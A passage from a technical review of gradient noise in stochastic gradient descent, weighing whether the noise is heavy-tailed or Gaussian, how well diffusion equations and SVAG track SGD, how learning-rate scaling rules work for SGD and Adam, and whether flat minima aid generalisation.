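| Independent, equal variances | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Independent, half with standard deviation 1 and half with 0.001 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.38 |
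| Equal variances, correlation 0.01 between every pair | 1.74 | 1.48 | 1.20 |
| Equal variances, correlation 0.1 between every pair | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.09 |

For independent stable noise with the same scale in every weight, the block length does not affect the estimate, so varying it is a simple check on a pooled estimate. The order of the list also matters, because the estimate would return to 2 if the strong and weak noise in the second row went into separate blocks.

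The estimator is also unaffected by the overall size of the noise. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise's standard deviation in every weight but leaves the correlations and the ratios between standard deviations unchanged, so the estimate barely changes. Gaussian noise with unequal variances would also produce estimates that hardly depend on the batch size. A pooled value near 1.1 is compatible with both stable and Gaussian noise, so it cannot by itself support the Lévy equation.

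### Measurements across batches

To avoid pooling, Xie and colleagues compared many batches at the same weights, using a three-layer network on MNIST and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. When they calculated the noise across weights, as Şimşekli and colleagues had done, the histogram resembled Lévy noise. The histogram across batches resembled Gaussian noise, at least for batch sizes above 16. They compared the histograms by eye, without a statistical test.

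*On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) adds such tests. It arranges the gradients in a matrix with the weights along one side and the iterations along the other. The entries have power-law tails across weights, as stable distributions with α below 2 do, but generally not across iterations. Across iterations, the noise in about two-thirds of the weights is consistent with a Gaussian, and larger batches bring the noise closer to Gaussian. The remaining third shows that the noise can be non-Gaussian without following a power law.

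In *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2019), Panigrahi and colleagues tested how batch size and training stage affect the noise. Every 100 steps, they drew 1,000 batches of the size used in training, calculated the noise of each, and projected it onto 1,000 random directions. They then ran two standard Gaussianity tests on the 1,000 values along each direction. For batches of 256 or more, the noise was close to Gaussian, at least early in training.

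Projecting the noise onto a random direction combines the noise in all weights. If that noise were stable with the same α below 2 and independent across weights, the projection would have that α too, and the tests could still detect it. But if the noise in each weight has finite variance and is only moderately non-Gaussian, combining many weights can make the projection look nearly Gaussian. The result is therefore stronger evidence against stable noise at these batch sizes than against other departures from a Gaussian.

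Testing each weight separately has a different problem, because it can count a weight's noise as Gaussian when the noise never varies. ReLU units that output zero pass back no gradient, so the noise in some weights can stay constant throughout the sample. This inflates the percentage of weights with Gaussian noise reported in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021), which tests AlexNet and ResNet layer by layer.

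### Fitting each weight separately

Battash, Wolf and Lindenbaum (2024), in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, accept the objection to pooling but still conclude that the noise is heavy-tailed. They took trained networks, chose about 10,000 weights at random, and computed the gradient of every batch in the data set without updating the weights. They then fitted a Gaussian and a symmetric stable distribution to each weight's noise and compared the squared errors of the two fits.

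They tested six image-recognition networks on 200,000 ImageNet pictures, with b = 32 and b = 64. The stable distribution fitted better for more than 99% of the weights, with average errors 6 to 25 times smaller. In CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and in three image generators, it fitted better for 88% to 97% of the weights, but its average errors were only 7% to 26% smaller.

In another experiment, they also fitted a stable distribution with one α for all weights. The table lists the average fitting errors for networks trained on CINIC-10, a set of small images, and for the language model BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

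| Network | Batch size | Gaussian | Stable, one α for all weights | Stable, separate α for each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 400 | 0.138 | 0.156 | 0.066 |
| ResNet34 | 400 | 0.157 | 0.233 | 0.114 |
| ResNet50 | 400 | 0.141 | 0.147 | 0.096 |
| BERT | 8 | 0.214 | 0.197 | 0.071 |
| BERT | 32 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.017 |

When all weights shared a single tail index α, the stable distribution fitted worse than the Gaussian in four of the five cases. These results count against the original equation of Şimşekli and colleagues, which also uses one α for all weights. Battash and colleagues replace it with an equation that gives each weight its own α. In their equation, SGD leaves a basin most easily along the weights with the lowest α. In ResNet18, the fitted α was lower in the layers near the output.

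The percentages exaggerate the case for stable noise. The Gaussian is the limit of the stable family as α approaches 2, so the best stable fit should almost never be worse than the best Gaussian fit, and even a small departure from a Gaussian can make it better. The large gaps on ImageNet show that the noise there is far from Gaussian. But a squared error over the whole histogram depends mostly on the centre, where most of the values lie, and hardly on the rare extremes that would carry SGD out of a basin. The published comparisons also leave out other distributions with a sharp peak and long tails, such as those with finite variance.

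The stage of training may explain part of the conflict with Xie and colleagues, who measured the noise at random initial weights, according to Battash and colleagues. Suppose a trained network fits 99% of its examples almost perfectly, and each remaining example has a gradient of +1 or −1 with equal probability. At b = 32, about 72% of batches contain no badly fitted example and have a gradient close to zero, while most of the others have a comparatively large gradient. The histogram of batch gradients has a high peak and long tails, but no value exceeds 1 in absolute value.

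Kurtosis, the mean fourth power of the noise divided by the square of its variance, measures how quickly averaging makes this noise Gaussian. It is 3 for a Gaussian and 100 for a single example here, an excess of 97. Averaging b independent draws divides the excess by b, which leaves about 3 at b = 32 and 0.1 at b = 1,000. Late in training, the noise can therefore look heavy-tailed in small batches and Gaussian in large ones, even though the individual gradients come from the same distribution.

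### Why a sample cannot show infinite variance

No finite sample can prove whether a distribution's variance is finite or infinite. Cutting off a stable distribution with α = 1.5 at a size that only one draw in a billion exceeds makes its variance finite, but 10,000 draws would almost certainly look the same as before. A distribution that is Gaussian except for one Cauchy draw in a billion has infinite variance, but a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly look purely Gaussian.

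If gradient noise has infinite variance, its sample variance tends to keep growing as more samples are drawn. For a stable distribution, the sample variance of N draws typically grows like N^(2/α − 1). With a thousand times as many draws, it increases about tenfold for α = 1.5 and 285-fold for α = 1.1. Li, Malladi and Arora report no such growth in their image-recognition experiments, which is hard to reconcile with an α near 1.1. They also cite measurements on BERT in which the variance had not converged after ten million samples.

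The shape of a tail is hard to confirm from samples, even when theory predicts it. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) simulates SGD for ten million steps on a regression with one weight, where theory predicts a power-law tail with exponent 2.9. A power law looked like the best fit, but a statistical test could not rule out a lognormal tail. (A variable is lognormal if its logarithm is Gaussian.) *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), which studies reinforcement learning, also says that estimating the tail index from finite samples is notoriously difficult. It suggests using sample kurtosis to compare how heavy-tailed distributions are at the same sample size, even when the true kurtosis does not exist.

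At fixed weights, the noise from a finite training set always has finite variance. It is still unclear whether the noise closely follows a stable distribution over the sizes and numbers of steps that matter for training.

### Tails between Gaussian and stable

The choice is also wider than Gaussian or stable. Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, study noise with tails heavier than those of most standard models but with all moments finite. In their definition, a variable X belongs to the class with parameter β > 1 if, for some scale K,

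E exp( (log(|X|/K + 1))^β ) ≤ 2.

The chance that |X| exceeds a large value t is then at most about exp(−c(log t)^β) for some constant c. At β = 1 this would be a power law, t^(−c). For any β above 1, the bound falls faster than every power of t, so all moments are finite. It still falls more slowly than exp(−ct^ε) for any ε > 0, so it allows heavier tails than the sub-Weibull class, which requires a bound of that form.

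The lognormal distribution belongs to this class for every β between 1 and 2, and over a limited range it can resemble a power law. If a lognormal variable's logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the probability of exceeding a threshold falls by a factor of 1.9 when the threshold doubles from 10, 3.8 when it doubles from 1,000, and 12 when it doubles from a million. For stable noise with α = 1.5, the factor stays at about 2.8. With batches of 32, the ImageNet sample gives 6,250 noise values for each weight. If they followed this lognormal distribution, the largest would typically be around 1,300, well below the values at which the two tails clearly differ.

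Tong and colleagues use the class to prove bounds, which hold with a specified probability, on how well plain SGD without clipping reduces the gradient. The bounds require a smooth loss, a small enough learning rate, and a limit on the product of the learning rate and the full gradient. Heavier tails weaken the bounds by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of the number of steps.

Researchers can therefore use this class to analyse frequent large gradients without assuming infinite variance. But if the noise has such tails, the power-law exit times of the Lévy view do not follow. The evidence that this class describes real gradient noise is indirect, because Tong and colleagues cite roughly lognormal gradients with respect to the outputs of intermediate layers, which are a different quantity from gradient noise.

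### Language models

Newer work on language models often uses the disputed estimator. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) samples gradient noise while training nanoGPT, a small language model, on the web-text collection C4. It reports heavy tails and estimates the tail index by the method of Şimşekli and colleagues, so the objection to pooling applies too. It also finds that the noise grows in proportion to the gradient. Combining noise from different training steps could therefore produce a heavy-tailed histogram even if the noise at each step were Gaussian.

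*Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) pools the noise within each weight matrix instead of over the whole network. In nanochat, a language model with 287 million parameters, the estimates were near 2 for the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different words. They were slightly lower for the matrices that feed into the hidden units of each block, and between about 1.18 and 1.27 for those that lead out of the hidden units. For an image-recognition network trained on CIFAR, the estimates were between about 1.12 and 1.25.

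The differences between matrices show that the estimator does not return a low value for every part of a large network. However, a low estimate for a matrix does not establish that it has stable noise. The gradient of an outgoing weight is proportional to the activity of its hidden unit, so weights from rarely active units can have much weaker noise than their neighbours. This variation in noise strength could lower the estimate, as the mixture of strong and weak Gaussian noise did in the worked example. The paper calls its estimates descriptive.

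*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring one number per batch, so it does not treat different weights as draws from one distribution. It fine-tunes a language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. At selected points in training, it holds these weights fixed, computes the gradient over the full training set, and subtracts it from the gradients of many batches of four examples. The length of each difference is the number for that batch. But four examples are very few for the central limit theorem to apply, and a long tail at this batch size could disappear at the batch sizes common in pretraining.

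The argument from finite data is also weaker for a language model trained on its text only once, because every step uses new examples. A stable distribution could in principle describe its gradient noise over a whole run.

### A measurement that could decide the matter

The most direct test would be to hold the weights fixed and record every training example's gradient, looking separately at a sample of individual weights and at the sharpest directions of the loss. For independently drawn batches, these gradients determine the noise distribution at every batch size. Repeating the measurement at several stages of training would show whether heavy tails appear only after the network fits most of its examples.

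The decisive test is to measure how the typical size of the noise changes with the batch size b. Under the stable scaling b^(1/α − 1), raising b from 32 to 3,200 would reduce it by a factor of 10 for α = 2, 4.6 for α = 1.5 and only 1.5 for α = 1.1. The test should use the median size, because the variance on a finite data set falls as 1/b whatever the shape of the tails. If the tails come from a small share of badly fitted examples, the median should fall at close to the Gaussian rate once each batch contains many of them. If the median instead follows the stable scaling with a constant α below 2 over a wide range of batch sizes, that would support the Lévy equation.

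Such a result would not show whether the tails affect the outcome of training. Li, Malladi and Arora found that SGD reached nearly the same test accuracy on CIFAR-10 as gradient descent with Gaussian noise of the same covariance.

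## Does the diffusion equation follow SGD at practical learning rates?

Matching SGD's accuracy with Gaussian noise tests only one of the SDE's two approximations. The other replaces discrete steps of size η with continuous motion. The weak-approximation theorems guarantee that both introduce little error if η is small enough, but Li, Malladi and Arora point out that in the worst case η must be exponentially small in the training time. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well the equation follows SGD at the learning rates people use.

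Li, Malladi and Arora separate the two changes by placing a third algorithm between SGD and the SDE. Noisy gradient descent updates

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇L(wₖ) + ηΣ(wₖ)^(1/2) zₖ,

where zₖ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Its steps have the same mean and covariance as SGD's, so it differs from SGD only in the shape of the noise. It differs from the SDE only in taking discrete steps.

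### Gaussian noise in place of batch noise

The comparison on CIFAR-10 used b = 125 for SGD and η = 0.8 for all three algorithms, with a tenfold cut in η after 24,000 steps. SGD reached a test accuracy of 89.4%, gradient descent with Gaussian noise 89.3% and full-batch gradient descent 75.5%. The first two also had similar training curves. Their test accuracies were again close on a VGG16 network, at 86.8% for SGD and 86.5% with Gaussian noise, and in a run with b = 500 and η = 3.2, at 82.3% and 82.5%.

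Many image-recognition networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages over the current batch. Each example's gradient then depends on the others in its batch, so the formula Σ = S/b no longer holds. To match the covariance, Li, Malladi and Arora therefore used group normalisation, which treats each example separately, and switched off random alterations of the images.

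Accuracy under full-batch gradient descent dropped suddenly during training, which they attribute to the interaction between normalisation and weight decay, a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The gap of 14 percentage points is therefore not a clean measure of how much noise helps.

Andreyev and Beneventano ran a similar test and seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared SGD at b = 16 with three noisy versions of gradient descent and tracked the sharpness of the full training loss. Sharpness levelled off well below 2/η under SGD, but not when they added isotropic Gaussian noise to gradient descent, or Gaussian noise that matched SGD's variance in each parameter but had no correlation between parameters. The third version, which gave each example a random Gaussian weighting in the loss, did reproduce SGD's lower sharpness. They conclude that injected noise fails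 to reproduce this effect even when its covariance equals SGD's, and that standard SDEs cannot describe where SGD converges.

The listed versions do not support such a broad conclusion. Uncorrelated noise matches only the diagonal of Σ, which can remove nearly all the noise in a sharp direction. If all of SGD's noise lies along one direction to which a million weights contribute equally, uncorrelated noise that matches SGD's variance in each weight has only a millionth of SGD's variance along that direction. Zhu and colleagues had already found that neither isotropic nor uncorrelated noise moved their network to flatter regions.

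The version with random weightings is a form of Gaussian noise injection. At any given point in training, the individual gradients are fixed vectors, so multiplying them by Gaussian factors and summing gives an exactly Gaussian step. If the factors have the same means and covariances as the shares that examples receive in a random batch, the step has mean −η∇L and covariance η²Σ(w), which makes it equivalent to the noisy gradient descent of Li, Malladi and Arora. Under this condition, Gaussian noise with the full covariance behaves much like SGD in both papers, in test accuracy in one and in sharpness in the other.

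The noise covariance Σ(w) also has to change with the weights. When batches differ in curvature, their gradients differ more the farther the weights move from the minimum, so Σ(w) grows. Noise that grows in the same way includes the effect of these curvature differences, which lower SGD's stability threshold. Andreyev and Beneventano argue that noise added to the gradient leaves this effect out, but their argument holds only for noise with a constant covariance.

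### Simulating the equation with SVAG

Testing the SDE itself also requires removing the discrete steps. Standard methods for simulating it would need the full gradient and the noise covariance at many points within each SGD step, which takes far too much computation for a large network. Lowering η at a fixed ratio η/b doesn't solve the problem either, because b must fall too, and a run with b = 128 reaches a batch size of 1 once η is 128 times smaller.

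Li, Malladi and Arora solve this with stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG), which splits each SGD step into l smaller ones. For every small step it draws two independent batches, with gradients g and g′, and updates

w ← w − (η/l) [ ½(1 + √(2l − 1)) g + ½(1 − √(2l − 1)) g′ ].

The two coefficients add up to 1, so the expected value of the combined gradient is still the full gradient. Their squares add up to l, so its covariance is lΣ. Each step of size η/l then adds noise with covariance (η/l)² · lΣ = η²Σ/l, and l such steps add η²Σ, the same as one SGD step. The corresponding SDE is therefore the same for every l. At l = 1 the coefficients are 1 and 0, which is ordinary SGD. At l = 16 they are about 3.3 and −2.3, so each step amplifies the difference between the two batch gradients.

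As l grows, the steps get shorter and the accumulated noise gets closer to Gaussian. The third moment of the noise summed over l small steps, which measures its skewness, is (3l − 1)/(2l²) times that of one SGD step, or about 9% at l = 16. Li, Malladi and Arora prove that for smooth losses, the averages of test functions under SVAG and under the SDE differ by at most C/l over a fixed time. Unlike the earlier theorems, which let η go to zero, this one keeps η at its practical value.

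In the two-example case with loss x², the stationary variance under SVAG is η/(1 − η/l), which converges to the SDE's value of η as l grows. At η = 0.5, the variance is 1 for SGD (l = 1), 0.57 for l = 4 and 0.52 for l = 16, compared with 0.5 for the SDE.

In a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 (b = 128, η = 0.8), the accuracy curves for values of l up to 32 stayed close to SGD's. They also stayed close for VGG16 with and without normalisation, for learning rates that rise and fall during training, and for both shuffled and independently drawn batches. In these settings, the discreteness of the steps and the non-Gaussian shape of the noise make little difference to accuracy.

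Even at an ordinary batch size of b = 128, two networks with group normalisation reached different accuracy on CIFAR-100 under SVAG than under SGD, and a larger l improved the accuracy. The approximation also failed for the residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with b = 1,024 and η = 6.4, where SVAG again converged as l grew, but to a different curve from SGD's. SGD gets worse in such large-batch runs while the SDE continues to do well, so the SDE can describe a good way to train even when it is a poor model of SGD.

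These experiments compare accuracy curves, which is a much weaker test than the theorem's criterion of agreement over all smooth test functions. Two algorithms can reach the same accuracy at minima of different sharpness, so matching accuracy is encouraging but indirect evidence that the diffusion equation predicts which minimum SGD reaches.

### The noise-to-signal condition and the linear scaling rule

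The failure at b = 1,024 is predictable for networks with normalisation layers. If normalisation follows every trainable layer, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. The loss is then constant along the line from the origin through w, and every batch gradient is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, a step of SGD with weight decay of strength c changes the squared length of the weights to

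|wₖ₊₁|² = (1 − ηc)²|wₖ|² + η²|gₖ|².

Weight decay shortens the weights and the gradient lengthens them. Li, Malladi and Arora assume that training with constant settings eventually reaches an equilibrium, where the two balance on average. Let G be the average of |∇L|² there (the signal) and N the average of Tr Σ (the noise). Since the mean of |g|² is G + N, the balance for SGD is

c(2 − ηc) E|w|² = η(G + N).

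Itô's formula gives a different balance for the SDE:

2c E|X|² = ηN.

The product ηc is tiny in practice, about 0.0004 in many of these experiments, so the important difference is the missing G. Without noise or weight decay, the continuous path would turn as it goes and keep a constant distance from the origin, while a discrete step goes off along the tangent and ends farther out. If the noise is much stronger than the signal, this hardly matters. If it is weaker, the SDE cannot match SGD in the length of the weights, the signal and the noise all at once. Li, Malladi and Arora prove that if all three agree to within a factor C, then

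G ≤ (C² − 1)N.

For C = √2, the value that worked well in their experiments, the squared full gradient must not exceed the variance of the noise.

The balance also suggests why full-batch training ran into trouble. Without noise, only the full gradient counteracts weight decay, so the weights shrink as that gradient becomes small. The gradient of a normalised network scales inversely with the length of its weight vector, so the same learning rate can then produce much larger relative changes in the weights.

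The best-known practical consequence of the SDE is the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate η by the same factor κ as the batch size b and keeps the number of passes through the data fixed. The SDE depends on η and b only through η/b, and κ times fewer steps of κ times the length take the same continuous time, so the equation predicts the same outcome. Practitioners use the rule to spread training over many processors. The ImageNet runs in the first section used it for batches of up to 8,192.

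The balance for SGD limits how far one can take the rule. With a learning rate of κη, E|w|² is proportional to κ times the sum of the new signal and the new noise. The rule should leave the signal unchanged and divide the noise by κ, which gives κG + N, compared with G + N before. The first term grows with κ, so the length of the weights cannot stay the same. If the squared lengths, signals and rescaled noises agree to within a factor C, it follows that

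κ ≤ C²(1 + N/G).

A single run with a small batch is enough to estimate the limit. For example, if the noise is three times as strong as the signal at b = 128 and C² = 2, the rule must break down above κ = 8, which corresponds to b = 1,024.

To test the limit, Li, Malladi and Arora measured N and G in small-batch runs of scale-invariant residual and VGG networks, then scaled up the batch size. They counted the rule as failing when the final test error was more than 20% above the lowest error they had achieved. The rule failed close to the predicted batch sizes, so in these runs it worked almost up to the limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it proves only that the rule must fail beyond the limit.

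The linear scaling rule can hold even when the SDE does not describe SGD. If the gradients of the individual examples hardly change over κ steps, those steps move the weights by −η/b times the sum of κb gradients, and so does one step with learning rate κη and batch size κb. This is true for any distribution of noise, including one with large jumps. Li, Malladi and Arora also give an example where the rule holds at every learning rate and batch size although the noise never becomes Brownian. The success of linear scaling is therefore not evidence that the noise is Brownian rather than Lévy.

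### A quadratic where the equation misses a divergence

The missing signal also matters in networks without normalisation. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, calculate its effect for a single weight x with the batch loss rx + ½Hx², where r and H are independent Gaussian numbers that change with each batch. The slope r has mean zero and variance d, and the curvature H has mean h and variance s². One SGD step turns x into (1 − ηH)x − ηr. Once the mean of x has reached zero, its variance V therefore changes in one step to

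(1 − 2ηh + η²(h² + s²)) V + η²d.

Setting this equal to V gives the stationary variance under SGD. The same calculation for the SDE gives a similar expression without the term ηh²:

V = ηd / (2h − ηh² − ηs²) for SGD, and V = ηd / (2h − ηs²) for the SDE.

With mean curvature h = 1 and curvature variance s² = 2, the results are:

| Learning rate | Variance under SGD | Variance under the SDE |
|---|---|---|
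| 0.1 | 0.059d | 0.056d |
| 0.3 | 0.27d | 0.21d |
| 0.5 | d | 0.5d |
| 0.6 | 3d | 0.75d |
| 0.8 | diverges | 2d |

The SDE's variance is off by about 6% at η = 0.1 and by a factor of two at η = 0.5. SGD's variance becomes infinite at η = 2/3, but the SDE's does so only at η = 1. Between these values, the SDE predicts stable fluctuations while SGD's variance grows exponentially, by 32% per step at η = 0.8. As in the earlier one-weight case, the SDE includes the differences between batches but leaves out the overshooting.

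Only the average over many runs diverges. At η = 0.8, a typical displacement still shrinks to about 60% of its size at each step, so the weight keeps returning to the minimum, but occasional excursions are large enough to make its variance infinite. The weight therefore has heavy tails even though r and H are both Gaussian. A later section covers this mechanism.

Ignashin and colleagues correct the equation by adding (∇L)² to the noise variance, which restores the missing term and gives the exact stationary variance. However, the mean displacement still shrinks too slowly. At η = 0.5, each SGD step multiplies it by 0.5, while the corrected equation multiplies it by 0.61.

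These errors should matter in real training, because the measurements of batch sharpness showed that networks often run close to their stability limit. In the quadratic, SVAG splits each step into l parts, which replaces ηh² with ηh²/l and leaves ηs² unchanged. SVAG with large l should therefore tolerate sharper minima than SGD. The accuracy curves of Li, Malladi and Arora cannot test this prediction, but measuring the sharpness at the end of such runs could.

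### How far the weights spread in sharp and flat directions

Another way to test the equation is to measure the variance of the weights in each direction. If the noise is isotropic, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model of the Gaussian view predicts the most variance in flat directions, where the pull back toward the minimum is weakest. If the noise covariance Σ is proportional to the Hessian, the model predicts the same variance in every direction. Ignashin and colleagues report that Feng and Tu instead found more variance in sharp directions than in flat ones in 2021, and named this the inverse variance–flatness relation.

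Part of the explanation may be that flat directions take longer to settle. Ignashin and colleagues assume that the noise variance in a direction of curvature h is γ(h + ε), where γ is a constant and ε a small number that allows for some noise even in flat directions. For small steps, and ignoring ε, the variance after k steps from a common starting point is then about

V = (ηγ/2)(1 − exp(−2ηhk)).

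The variance in every direction approaches the same level, ηγ/2, but at very different speeds. After 1,000 steps at η = 0.01, a direction with h = 1 has reached this level. A direction with h = 0.1 has reached 86% of it, one with h = 0.01 only 18%, and one with h = 0.001 about 2%. Weights measured at this point would vary more in sharp directions, even though the stationary variances are equal. At larger learning rates, overshooting also raises the stationary variance in sharp directions, by a third at ηh = 0.5 if all batches have the same curvature.

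In a nearly flat direction, V grows by about η²γ(h + ε) per step and shows no sign of levelling off during the run. Ignashin and colleagues conclude that SGD near such a minimum has no stationary distribution, but this is strictly true only of exactly flat directions. At η = 0.01, V in a direction with h = 0.001 would level off after about 100,000 steps.

The SDE predicts the same slow growth, so the result is evidence against the Gibbs density and other stationary distributions rather than against the SDE. The slow growth also fits the drift view, in which any noise along a connected set of minima moves the weights on a time scale of 1/η² steps.

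To test the theory, Ignashin and colleagues first trained a very small version of the language model NanoGPT on Shakespeare, for which they could calculate the Hessian exactly. As predicted, the variance levelled off in sharp directions and kept growing in flat ones. They then trained a version with 6.6 million weights on Wikipedia text and started 50 independent SGD runs from the same point. They followed the 20 sharpest directions at learning rates of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, fitting γ at the smallest rate and using the same value for the other two.

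The variance levelled off at a value roughly proportional to η. As η rose, the discrete formula continued to fit, but the SDE increasingly underestimated the variance. Within these 20 directions, the final variance hardly depended on curvature, which agrees with noise proportional to the Hessian but does not reproduce Feng and Tu's relation. The larger test did not cover flat directions, where the slow approach to equilibrium would show.

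### Scaling rules for Adam

Most language models train with Adam or a variant of it instead of plain SGD. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient g and of its square,

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

and moves the weight by −ηm/√v, apart from small corrections. RMSprop, a related method, uses g itself in place of m. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived SDEs for both methods and proved that they are weak approximations of order 1. The equations lead to a square-root scaling rule: when multiplying b by κ, multiply η by √κ.

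A single weight with a constant slope a and gradient noise of standard deviation σ shows why. If σ is much larger than a, √v is close to σ, so each RMSprop step moves the weight by about −ηg/σ. The table gives the displacement after k steps.

| | Mean displacement | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | −kηa | kη²σ² |
| RMSprop, strong noise | −kηa/σ | kη² |

Quadrupling the batch size halves σ and, for the same number of passes, divides k by four. Both entries stay the same if η quadruples for SGD, which is the linear rule, or doubles for RMSprop. RMSprop divides by √v, which removes the noise level from the size of the step. A larger batch therefore already makes each step follow the slope more closely, so η has to grow less.

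Since the variance is kη², one step of RMSprop or Adam corresponds to η² units of continuous time, compared with η for SGD. The running averages cover about 1/(1 − β) steps and must span the same amount of continuous time after scaling, so 1 − β has to grow in proportion to the batch size. Quadrupling the batch size would change β₂ from 0.999 to 0.996 and β₁ from 0.9 to 0.6. At ten times the original batch size, β₁ reaches zero, so the rule cannot be applied to larger batches.

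As with SGD, the approximation needs noise stronger than the signal. If σ is much smaller than a, every step has length close to η in the same direction. Over one unit of continuous time, which is 1/η² steps, the weight would travel about 1/η, which grows without limit as η goes to zero. Malladi and colleagues prove that no SDE approximation exists in this case. They also assume that the noise is not heavy-tailed. In experiments on images and text, a version of SVAG for these methods closely matched their test accuracy.

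Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, object that equations derived for strong noise are accurate mainly near minima, where the full gradient is small, so the scaling rule may not hold throughout training. They derive new equations under weaker assumptions. The simplest is for SignSGD, which moves each weight by η against the sign of its gradient. With Gaussian noise, the average step is

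−η erf(a/(√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument goes from 0 to infinity.

For a slope of 0.1σ, the average step is 0.08η, and quadrupling the batch size almost exactly doubles it, as the square-root rule requires. For a slope of 3σ, the average step is 0.997η, and a larger batch hardly changes it. The square-root rule therefore has no basis in this equation early in training, when gradients are large compared with the noise. Near a minimum, the expected loss of SignSGD levels off at a value roughly proportional to ησ, compared with ησ² for SGD. Keeping these values constant as the batch size b changes again gives the square-root rule for SignSGD and the linear rule for SGD.

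Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues simulated their equations on several kinds of small network, including a transformer, and found that the equations followed RMSprop and Adam more closely than the earlier SDEs did. They also derived a scaling rule for AdamW, a variant of Adam with a separate weight-decay step, and tested it on a language model with 160 million parameters, trained on up to 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This tests an SDE-based rule directly in language-model training, but on a model far smaller than those in wide use in 2026.

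Some work on larger batches does not use SDEs. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, note that SDE derivations usually let β₁ and β₂ go to 1 as η goes to zero, whereas real training keeps them fixed. At β₁ = 0.9, Adam's moving average of the gradient covers only about the last ten steps. They instead replace Adam with an approximately equivalent algorithm that has no memory, and calculate how β₁ and β₂ change its tendency to move towards flat regions.

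The paper's theory favours the usual choice for small batches, with β₂ much closer to 1 than β₁ is (such as β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999), and favours β₁ and β₂ close to each other for large batches. Experiments with small language models that overfit their data, and a larger single-pass run, support these qualitative predictions. The paper also notes that recent large-model training often lowers β₂ to 0.95, partly for stability.

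The SDE-based rule also lowers β₂ as the batch grows, but it multiplies 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by the same factor, so the ratio between how far back the two averages reach stays fixed, for example at 100. The rule is designed to reproduce the small-batch run, whereas Cattaneo and Shigida look for settings that favour flatness. The two recommendations also apply at different noise levels. In Cattaneo and Shigida's theory, the preference reverses around the simple noise scale, Tr S/|∇L|², which is the batch size at which noise and signal are equally strong. Well above it, noise no longer dominates and the SDEs for Adam lose their justification.

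## Is noise needed for good generalisation, and do flat minima provide it?

Cattaneo and Shigida look for settings that favour flat minima because many researchers expect such minima to generalise better. The case for gradient noise rests on two claims, that noise leads SGD to flatter minima and that flatter minima have lower test error. Experiments on image-recognition networks trained for many passes over the data support the first claim well, whether noise acts by escape, by drift or by lowering the stability threshold. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker.

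### Why flatness might help

The usual argument that flat minima generalise better compares the training loss with the test loss, the average loss on new data from the same source. If the two have the same shape near a minimum, but the test loss is shifted by a small displacement x, then the test loss at the trained weights is ½xᵀHx above its minimum, where H is the Hessian. A shift of 0.1 raises the test loss by 0.5 in a direction of curvature 100, but by only 0.005 in a direction of curvature 1.

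This assumes that the size of the shift does not depend on the curvature, but in simple models it does. Take one weight with curvature h, and let S be the variance of the single-example gradients. At the minimum of the test loss, the training gradient is an average over n examples, so its variance is S/n. It displaces the training minimum by its own size divided by h, and the expected cost is

½h · S/(nh²) = S/(2nh).

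With S fixed, a sharper minimum is better. If S = h, as for a classification network whose predicted probabilities are accurate, the increase in loss is 1/(2n) at any curvature. A given shift raises the loss more in a sharp direction, but the data also determine the weight more precisely there.

A second argument is that flat minima should reduce overfitting because their weights can be described briefly. Rounding the weights at a flat minimum hardly changes the loss, so a short description is enough, and models with short descriptions should overfit less. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces this argument to work by Hinton and Zemel and by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

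PAC-Bayes bounds turn this idea into a theorem about networks with randomly perturbed weights. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every weight. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average test loss of the perturbed network then exceeds its average training loss by at most about √(K/(2n)), with high probability and up to a small logarithmic term. The number K measures how far the distribution of the perturbed weights is from a reference distribution fixed before training. If the reference is a Gaussian of standard deviation s₀ around the starting weights w₀,

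K = (p/2)(s²/s₀² − 1 − log(s²/s₀²)) + |w − w₀|²/(2s₀²).

Raising s towards s₀ lowers K, but it also raises the training loss by about ½s² Tr H. Tr H is smaller at a flat minimum, so s can be larger for the same increase in loss, which lowers the bound.

If we ignore the last term of K, the square root for a million weights and 50,000 examples is 4.3 at s = 0.1s₀ and 0.32 at s = 0.9s₀. The first value is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1, so this version of the bound is informative only if the network tolerates perturbations almost as large as s₀. A high bound also doesn't prove that a sharp minimum generalises badly, because the true test loss may be far below the bound.

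*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) distinguishes PAC-Bayes bounds from bounds that cover all minima below a given sharpness at once. It notes that the latter become vacuous when the permitted Hessian trace is too large.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

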